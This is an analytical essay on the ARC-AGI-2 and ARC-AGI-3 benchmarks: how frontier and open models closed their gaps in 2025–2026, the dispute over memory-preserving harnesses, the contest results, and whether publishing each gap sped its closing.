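OpenAI's figures give mixed evidence on whether GPT-5.2 had special practice for ARC-AGI-2. *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the ARC-AGI-2 score tripled, from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the collection of unpublished mathematics problems, the score rose only from 12.5% to 14.6%. A general improvement in reasoning might be expected to raise the mathematics score more. But OpenAI also reported a large gain on GDPval, a test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, where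 GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Special practice is therefore not the only possible explanation for the ARC-AGI-2 gain.

A comparison within NVIDIA suggests more clearly that training on similar puzzles matters. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general model that ARC Prize lists in October 2026, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, the NVARC team had reached 24% with a small model trained heavily on artificial puzzles. Nemotron was tested on a different hidden set and may not have done much reasoning, but the ability to solve these puzzles clearly doesn't come automatically with every newer model.

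Practice can't account for the whole rise, though. NVARC's researchers had a strong incentive to generate as many useful puzzles as they could, but they scored only 24% with a small model at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The frontier models probably did better because they combined whatever practice they had with much stronger general reasoning and more computation. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

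### Why the organisers thought something was still missing

When the contest results came out in December 2025, ARC Prize argued that AI models' reasoning was "tied to model knowledge". On this view, a reasoning model can reliably automate a type of work if its training has covered the subject well and a computer can check the answers. Competition mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and AI systems had reached gold-medal level in both that year. ARC puzzles also meet them once a model has seen enough of the format. Where either condition fails, the organisers expected models to struggle with problems that people can solve.

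The organisers concede that the change since 2024 was real. A reasoning model can solve puzzles somewhat unlike anything in its training, whereas even in March 2026 the newest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning. The organisers ranked the invention of such reasoning with that of the transformer. But they object that reasoning models can go only a limited way beyond their existing knowledge, while people can reason about unfamiliar things.

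This account fits the evidence from ARC-AGI-2, but it is hard to test. If a model succeeds, a sceptic can always say its training must have covered that kind of problem, and outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish their training data. The account also exaggerates the difference between models and people. Doctors reason much better about illness than about engines, and a person who has solved a hundred grid puzzles is presumably better at the next one.

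The organisers' explanation would be more convincing if it predicted new results. If they are right, a model that has mastered grid puzzles should fail when the format changes, even if the new task requires no special knowledge. Frontier models did fail at first, scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026. But the new test also required them to explore and set their own goals, so the unfamiliar format may not have been the only reason.

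AI systems had closed the accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 by the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, more than 30 points above the average tester, and the puzzles were hidden, so it can't have memorised their answers from the public set. Whatever its training included, it could interpret symbols and combine rules in most puzzles it hadn't seen. The organisers had written in December that the remaining accuracy gap was mostly a matter of engineering, which looks right given how quickly Google and OpenAI closed it.

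ARC Prize thought closing the efficiency gap still required "science and ideas". Since launching ARC-AGI-2, it had published a cost next to each score, so that readers could see if a company had reached a high score by spending more. Human testers in the study cost about $17 per puzzle, though ARC Prize thought the true minimum was closer to $2 to $5. Opus 4.5 cost only $2.20 per puzzle, but it solved fewer puzzles than the average tester.

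The cost per puzzle leaves out what a company spends on training. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, a system that needs a million practice puzzles is much less intelligent than one that reaches the same score after a hundred. The human testers had a short tutorial and then learned each rule from a few examples. If the frontier models had the practice that the organisers suspect, they have caught up with people in skill at the puzzles but still learn less efficiently, which is the gap ARC was meant to expose.

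Open systems were still well behind at the end of 2025, and no one had won the grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that 2026 would be the test's last year on Kaggle and that the top score would win the grand prize. The organisers decided to make the hidden tasks in their next test different in kind from the public ones, so that practising on published examples would help much less.

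## 2026: a third published gap, ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, a month after Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think came within half a point of the grand prize threshold on ARC-AGI-2. The new test consists of 135 small video games, which the organisers call environments. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the buttons do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning.

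### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. A move can be pressing one of five keys, undoing or clicking on a cell, though not every game uses all of these. Nothing on the screen changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that the games should test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. One public game, cd82, shows how these work together. It has a bucket, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. The player explores by pressing keys to see which one turns the bucket and which one dips it. Modelling means working out that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes. Goal-setting means guessing, without being told, that the goal is to copy the picture. The player then plans a series of turns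 and dips, and changes the plan if the paint ends up in the wrong place.

Grid puzzles also required modelling, but their examples always showed what a finished answer looked like. Goal-setting is therefore the biggest addition in ARC-AGI-3, along with having to gather evidence.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine everything the player has learned so far. The organisers wanted random button-pressing to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient about tutorials. Random play wins the tutorial of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries. The organisers had reason to worry about programs winning by trial and error, because in a trial contest in the summer of 2025 the winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden games mostly by learning which moves changed the picture and trying a great many of them.

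The organisers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, usually for less than ten minutes, and the organisers kept only games that at least two people finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, this is what they mean when they say people can solve 100% of the test.

Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 hidden games are split equally between the semi-private and private sets. They are harder than the public games and deliberately different in kind.

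### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves as well as wins. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the person took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. Without the squaring it would get 10%, which the organisers thought too generous to a program that tries everything. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

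In practice, that AI would score zero, because ARC Prize would stop it at about 50 moves. A full test of a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median person's moves on a level.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves on every level, and an AI finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 moves before getting stuck. It scores 100%, 25% and 6.25% on those levels, which gives it 11% for the game. A player who finishes every level in twice the baseline number of moves gets 25%. To reach 85%, a player who is equally efficient throughout can take only about 8% more moves than the baseline.

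ARC Prize changed the baseline soon after the launch. The Decoder reported that the original rules compared an AI with the second-best of ten first-time players and gave no credit for beating that player. Since April, ARC Prize has used the upper median of those who finished the level, such as the third-best of five, and has let unusually efficient play on one level make up for some waste on another. The paper gives the limit for one level as 115%, but its formula would allow 132%. Either way, a whole game cannot score above 100%.

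The launch scores changed as well, though every model stayed below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and took the lead from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline can't explain that drop, so ARC Prize presumably changed something else at the same time.

People don't average 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible because a few wasted moves lower the score so much. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. That is hard to believe, because about half the people who finish a level take more moves than the baseline, and others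 don't finish at all.

### How two leading models failed

ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* on 1 May 2026. The organisers studied 160 recorded runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively on the semi-private games. They wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it move by move, and checked the findings by hand.

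In the most common failure, a model identified what a move did but not how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture and scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout. The designers had kept letters, numbers and familiar icons out of the games so that cultural knowledge wouldn't help. Here that knowledge hurt the models, which wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game.

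Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but the second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus, still acting on its theory, kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

ARC Prize described the difference between the models in terms of compression, which means reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus 4.7 compressed too readily and then stuck to a wrong rule. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game built on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to explanations based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

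From a score of 0.43%, a developer learns only that the model is bad at these games. The analysis shows where learning breaks down and suggests some obvious things to try, such as training a model to check why it won before it relies on the same theory again. ARC Prize also released its analysis tools, so any company could repeat the analysis on its own models. It didn't say how to fix the failures, though, and a large laboratory could have examined its own model's runs without help. The organisers mainly saved other people some work and told them where to look, which is what Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

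OpenAI says that ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5 inspired it to examine how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing. This is unusually direct evidence that a published diagnosis influenced a frontier lab, but the problem OpenAI reported finding was in the test set-up.

### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores rose slowly until the summer and then very fast. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The November figures under the Standard harness come from Faisal, and those for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from Alberto and ARC Prize.

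| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

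ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the score must come from the Provider Adapter, since the Standard score is much lower.

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto called the result scandalously good and scandalously bad. The score was about 18 times GPT-5.5's, but the model, which people were already using to work on unsolved mathematical problems, still did very badly at games that an ordinary person can learn in a few minutes. He noted that if you simply extended the line on the chart, the test would be finished by the end of the year.

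Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. It also solved five games that no model had solved before.

In the spring, Chollet had said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. By that standard, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months was a large step, even without the more generous harness.

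The gap has closed only for the best models of a few companies. Being good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at ARC-AGI-3's games. In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results from October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although they scored 78.1% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The dispute over OpenAI's settings

The launch paper said the official leaderboard would not use a harness. ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who prepared it for the test. But some software has to show the model the game and control what it can see of its earlier moves. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, which contained an instruction to win and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

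On 29 July, five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI objected that this simple arrangement had crippled its model in two ways.

The harness discarded the model's hidden chain of thought after every move. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol worked out in its hidden reasoning that the bucket's direction decided where the paint would go, then replied with only the key that turns the bucket. On the next turn, it could see that it had turned the bucket but not why. It had to work out the game again before each move unless it had left itself a good note.

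The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 pictures, and fewer when a move set off an animation. In a long game, the model would have lost access to the first level well before the end.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, replaces old parts of the record with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to start over on every turn.

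This suggests another possible explanation for the behaviour ARC Prize diagnosed in GPT-5.5. A model that keeps dropping good ideas and starting again may have trouble committing to a theory, or it may not remember having had one. ARC Prize ran that analysis in a special mode in which GPT-5.5 described its thinking more fully, so the model may have had a better record of its earlier ideas than usual. But ARC Prize attributed to the model at least some behaviour that the harness could have caused.

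OpenAI's new score wasn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games. Without the new settings, Sol scored a little under 60% as high on the hidden games as on the public ones. If that ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the hidden games, still behind Opus 5.

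ARC Prize first defended its standardised approach as the fair way to compare companies. Chollet then said that general settings available to any customer are acceptable, but a harness built for the test or containing knowledge about it is not. He said the organisers had gone back and forth with OpenAI about how to test its models, especially about compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies made comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if everyone could see the settings and the cost.

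Chollet's distinction seems right. An AI that people will use with its memory switched on should also take the test that way at least once. But ARC Prize had promised in the launch paper to measure only a model, and this means it no longer does. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds the memory features.

### Was the ingredient in the model or in its memory?

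GPT-6 Astra's results on 3 September show how much the memory features mattered. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long it reasons before each reply.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
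| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Extra thinking made a large difference under the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, it also saved money, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting really removes the hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and the high score must have come from the better record of the game or from what Astra wrote in its visible replies.

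TNW's conclusion that the harness had outperformed the reasoning is true of Astra, but it doesn't show that the harness closed the gap. Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW, which had made the comparison itself, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, and giving Astra the memory features raised it by another 37. The same kind of features had raised Sol's score by only 25 points, on easier games, so better memory evidently helps more when the model can use it well.

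Outsiders found that the right procedure could help a good deal more than memory alone. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which they released in July. It makes a model play roughly as follows:

1. Decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write the rules of the game, as far as the model understands them, as a computer program.
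3. Check the program against every move so far, and correct it wherever it predicts the wrong result.
4. Use the program to try out plans, and make the moves only when a plan works there.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Zeng and colleagues didn't change the model's weights, so if their result is reliable, Sol could already do nearly all of the reasoning the public games required but lacked a way to organise it.

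There are good reasons to discount the figure. The researchers reported it themselves, and anyone can study the public games. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score, which could only raise the total. ARC Prize had already seen that harnesses can generalize poorly. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. With the Duke University harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

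Even so, the systems that did well tended to use code or symbolic notation. Schema had models write rules as programs, and the Duke harness let a model search its past moves with code. Opus 5 wrote equations without any such help. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

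So the models most plausibly lacked the habit of writing down a compact theory of the game, testing it and carrying it forward. The organisers' analysis in May had described a similar failure. The habit requires memory, because a model can't refine a theory it has forgotten. In July, engineers could supply the habit from outside the model, and by September a model showed it unprompted. The launch paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as chain-of-thought prompting did in o1. But nothing in these results shows that OpenAI got this idea from a published harness. The habit may instead have come from training models to write and check code, which companies do extensively for other reasons.

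ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models without the memory features that OpenAI was already selling to customers. The gap that the organisers published in March was therefore smaller than it looked, but nobody has rerun the launch models with better memory to find out by how much.

The scores could also reflect practice on similar games. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but a company can invent thousands of its own games, and outsiders can't check what a model trained on.

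### The open contest

In 2026, ARC Prize offered $2 million in prizes for ARC-AGI-3, ARC-AGI-2 and papers, and again listed accelerating the discovery of AGI among its goals. The results came out on 4 December. According to Faisal, the two contests drew 8,466 teams (some must have been counted twice), and the organisers received 708 papers, up from 90 the year before.

Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The previous year's best score was 24.03%. The four teams shared a $150,000 bonus, and Chen received about $450,000 in total. All the winning programs run offline and are open source, so ARC-AGI-2 now has a published method that performs about as well as the leading commercial models did in the summer. Much smaller systems also improved, and one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch,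 reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score isn't comparable with the companies' scores because it was achieved on the private games by a program built for this test. ARC Prize excludes such programs from its official leaderboard, arguing that they show how clever their makers are, but awards them prize money in the contest.

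An earlier version of the Tufa Labs program, called The Duck, came first in a mid-contest round that closed on 30 June and offered $37,500 in prize money for open entries. According to ARC Prize, The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, which wrote and ran Python code to examine the game, chose a move, looked at the result and repeated. The Duck discarded its oldest messages to save space, much as ARC Prize's own harness had done, though anything the model had stored in the running Python session presumably survived.

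The team reported that its handmade tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. It attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the game as an image as well as text. The third-place entry also got its best result with most of its extra components switched off. These are reports from a few contestants, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that much of what an open entry needed was a good general model and somewhere to run code. Companies that release open models supply the general model for reasons that have little to do with ARC.

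Alexis Fox, who had led the work on Duke's harness, and her co-authors won first place for papers in 2026. Their approach gives the model a memory by keeping a complete history of what it saw and did, which it can search with code. In earlier years, the paper award had gone to unusual ways of solving puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the organisers want it to measure an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. Case and Danger call its subject open-ended innovation, and have already sketched how their symbolic program might attempt it.

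The organisers argue that frontier AI can now work through an open problem exhaustively once somebody has formalised it. They cite recent mathematical results, including OpenAI's reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and think such work uses the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. In their view, AI still needs people for the ideas that turn a vague question into a precise one.

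This claim about what is missing has no test yet, and the test will be harder to design than the earlier ones. A grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a winning move, so a computer can score both. It is much less clear how a computer could tell a new idea from an old one that its makers had never come across. The first three tests also relied on things that ordinary people do easily, and most people rarely invent anything important. ARC Prize will need small inventions that a member of the public can make in a few minutes and that an AI trained on large amounts of text can't look up.

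## Whether publishing the gaps sped their closing

AI systems closed the three gaps in 61, 11 and 5 months, counting from each launch to the first score near 85%. These figures depend heavily on where the count starts and which score ends it, so the shorter times may not mean that the organisers became better at getting a gap closed.

| Test | Count starts | Count ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
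| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019, Chollet's paper | December 2024, o3 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024, the prize | December 2024, o3 | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025, launch | February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025, launch | December 2026, open contest | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2025, preview | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, launch | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | 5 |
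| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, launch | Still open in December 2026 with the Standard harness (best score 81.2%) | More than 8 |

The gap named by ARC-AGI-1 took five years to close counting from its publication in 2019, or half a year counting from the start of the prize in June 2024. Chollet published a claim, a test and a suggested remedy together, and scores barely moved for four years, so publishing a gap isn't enough to close it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, three months after the prize started, so the closing time alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

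The five months for ARC-AGI-3 are also a little misleading. Vahdati and colleagues date the test from July 2025, when ARC Prize released a preview of six games, which more than 1,200 people played. The organisers built many more games before the full launch, but developers already knew that the gap was in playing a game with no instructions or stated goal. Counted from the preview, ARC-AGI-3 took slightly longer to close than ARC-AGI-2.

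### Two tests without a diagnosis

Other hard tests from the same years came with no theory of what AI lacked. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains math problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest problems form Tier 4. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, asks expert-level questions on many subjects. If scores on these tests rose as fast as ARC scores, general progress in AI could explain much of the rise on ARC.

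The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score on text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026.

Odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed, are a better way to compare these rises than percentage points, because a point means more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while going from 85% to 95% raises them from 5.7 to 19. The last column below gives the average time the odds took to double.

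| Test | Starting score | Later score | Months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, open teams before the prize | 20.6% (2020) | 34.3% (early 2024) | About 45 | About 45 |
| ARC-AGI-1, open teams in the first contest year | 34.3% (June 2024) | 55.5% (November 2024) | 5 | 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2, open teams | 24.03% (December 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) | 12 | 2.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2, companies' models | 3.0% (spring 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 | 1.5 |
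| ARC-AGI-3, companies' models, Standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | About 19 | About 6 |

The companies' models improved on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath at the same average pace, though the exact match is a coincidence because the inputs are rough. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If that share of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the starting score on the rest would have been nearer 9%, which changes the doubling time only to 1.6 months. The ARC-AGI-2 doubling time is more sensitive to the starting score. ARC Prize guessed that the version of o3 shown in December 2024 might have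 scored 15% to 20%, and starting from there gives 2.3 months.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than twice as fast as on either, but its scoring method exaggerates improvement. A model that wins every level scores 11% if it takes three times as many moves as a human, and 69% if it takes 1.2 times as many. The odds grow eighteenfold between those two scores, even though the number of levels won stays the same.

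If the odds on ARC-AGI-2 had grown only as fast as those on Humanity's Last Exam, reaching 84.6% would have taken about 42 months instead of 11. By this comparison, publishing the gap saved more than two and a half years, whereas it saved no time when FrontierMath is the comparison.

FrontierMath is the better comparison because ARC Prize itself grouped ARC-AGI-2 with mathematics and programming, as subjects that reasoning models could master with "no new science needed". On that account, models mastered ARC-AGI-2 for the same reason they mastered competition mathematics, and nobody had to name what AI was missing. A developer can make millions of new puzzles or mathematics problems and check the answers automatically. Many of the exam's questions require knowledge of obscure facts, and new questions of that kind are much harder to make.

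The highest achievable score on the exam may also be well below 100%. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the breakthroughs on this exam to scaling rather than new ways of reasoning, but they cite only the paper that introduced the exam, which came out before most of the rise in scores.

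GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. That suggests a common cause, but scores on ARC and FrontierMath did not always rise together. GPT-5.2 improved far more on ARC-AGI-2 than on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so something particular to ARC may have helped it.

This comparison can show at most whether a diagnosis speeds progress more than any famous hard test would. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had published a test, because FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were famous too, and companies reported their scores prominently. On these figures, the diagnosis added little speed for ARC-AGI-2, and its effect for ARC-AGI-3 is unclear.

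### What else could explain the timing

The 85% mark means different things on different tests, but the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 gaps would have closed in the same months if the mark had been the average person's score. On ARC-AGI-2, that average was 60%, and the leading score rose from 54% in December 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, OpenAI put the average at 48%. Astra passed that figure on the harder hidden games in September, even with the Standard harness.

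Scores depend on the harness. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Google has closed the gap by the first measure but is only about halfway by the second. Most of the launch models were never run with a provider adapter, so the table of odds uses Standard scores at both ends.

Training on ARC's public data could make its scores rise faster than scores on other tests, and there is good evidence that companies' models had seen ARC puzzles. But FrontierMath isn't a clean comparison either. OpenAI paid for its development and, by Epoch's account, has had access to many of the problems. If OpenAI used them to guide its training, even indirectly, scores on the two tests rose at the same pace partly because both were targets.

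Test makers also choose questions by looking at what models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, and ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 around the failures of reasoning models. This lowers the starting score. Even a new model that is no better overall will probably score somewhat higher, because it makes different mistakes.

A prize launched just before a problem becomes solvable will also seem to have produced the solution. The founders launched theirs in June 2024, a year after MindsAI had shown that test-time training worked on ARC and three months before o1 came out. They didn't know that o1 was coming, and they thought progress had stalled, so an expected solution was probably not their reason for choosing that date. But they were lucky, because the same prize started in 2020 might have paid for several years of slightly better brute-force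 search.

### Ideas, attention and targets

Publishing a gap could help close it sooner by spreading an idea about what to build, bringing people and money to the problem, or giving developers something to train on. These effects are easier to trace for the open teams because they had to publish what they did.

Ideas spread among the contestants. MindsAI described test-time training on podcasts, the ARChitects published their own version, and NVARC built on that to win in 2025. Case and Danger then added their symbolic program to NVARC's. But test-time training came from the contestants, not from Chollet's diagnosis, and the guided program search he recommended did not produce a winning entry in 2024 or 2025. His general view of intelligence has spread more successfully. In the press release for the 2026 winners, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*,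 the initiative's founder, Simon Frieder, says that what matters for AGI is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's 2019 definition.

The evidence that attention and money sped progress is strongest in the first contest year. Before the prize, the open teams' odds of solving a private puzzle had taken almost four years to double. They more than doubled again within five months of the launch. At the old pace, the teams would not have reached their score of 55.5% until early 2029.

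Better language models account for part of the progress, since several of the strongest entries used models released only that year. But Agnis Liukis's brute-force program improved greatly on the 2020 winner without using a language model, so at least some of the progress came from work that people could have done earlier.

The effect of attention after that is harder to judge. The number of teams hardly changed in 2025. In 2026 it reached 3,543 for ARC-AGI-2 and 4,923 for ARC-AGI-3, according to the winners' press release, and Faisal puts total entries at 98,208, more than six times the previous year's number. Scores also rose a great deal. But people may have joined because good open models had made winning possible. Chollet said in 2024 that researchers flock to a test after somebody makes a breakthrough on it. If so, the increase in participation was partly a result of progress.

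The open teams also treated ARC as a training target, as the contest intended. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. Training on so many puzzles of one kind will improve results on that kind, but it may do little for anything else.

There is hardly any evidence that ARC spread an idea to the frontier labs. The approach behind o3 was in circulation before the prize existed. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published its detailed diagnosis of two leading models on 1 May 2026, and the press repeated it in plain language. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 had found the right kind of move by step 23, but then aimed at the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record about ten weeks later. That might be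 enough time to adjust a model's final training, but OpenAI has said only that the diagnosis led it to examine how Sol played.

The prize money can't have meant much to these companies. By ARC Prize's estimate, o3's expensive run on the hidden puzzles would have cost a customer about three quarters of that year's grand prize. OpenAI couldn't have won that prize, but it did get publicity. Once the leading companies were reporting ARC scores with their new models, someone at each presumably had a reason to want a higher score.

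The companies also had strong commercial reasons to develop the same abilities. Alberto says they have become obsessed with software and agents because that is where business customers spend money. An agent that works on a large program for hours has to explore, plan and remember what it learns, much like a player of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI mentions that Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, and that it was puzzled by Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores. This suggests that OpenAI expected its general training to be enough.

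That leaves the training target as the most likely way ARC sped up the rise in the labs' scores. Results across the three versions fit this explanation. Vahdati and colleagues found that methods of every kind scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In the autumn of 2026, models that scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. If practice on a published test had taught these models to learn new things in general, more of their skill should have carried over. However, ARC-AGI-3 demands more than the grid puzzles did, so some drop was likely even without special practice.

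The prize probably brought the open teams' results on ARC-AGI-1 forward by a year or more, mainly by attracting attention and money, and then through the sharing of methods. It probably affected the frontier labs much less. It may have brought their high scores forward by some months, and the underlying abilities by less.

### ARC Prize's own claims

In its 2025 results, ARC Prize said it was proud of ARC's impact at the frontier of AI research and that the test had "catalyzed" several open-source refinement methods. It also said it believed that "the team that eventually builds AGI is thinking about ARC today". On its website, the foundation called itself "The North Star to AGI" and said its mission was to guide researchers, industry and regulators toward AGI.

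The claim about open-source methods is well supported. Two of the three top papers of 2025 have ARC-AGI in their titles, and probably no one would have written *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* if the test had been unknown. The general idea of a refinement loop, however, is much older than ARC.

The claim about the frontier is weaker. ARC Prize supports it mostly by noting that companies report their scores, which shows that they pay attention to the benchmark but not that they would have progressed more slowly without it. The belief about the team that builds AGI would prove little even if it were right, since that team would surely be thinking about many other tests too. ARC Prize also depends on donors and sponsors, so it has an interest in seeming influential.

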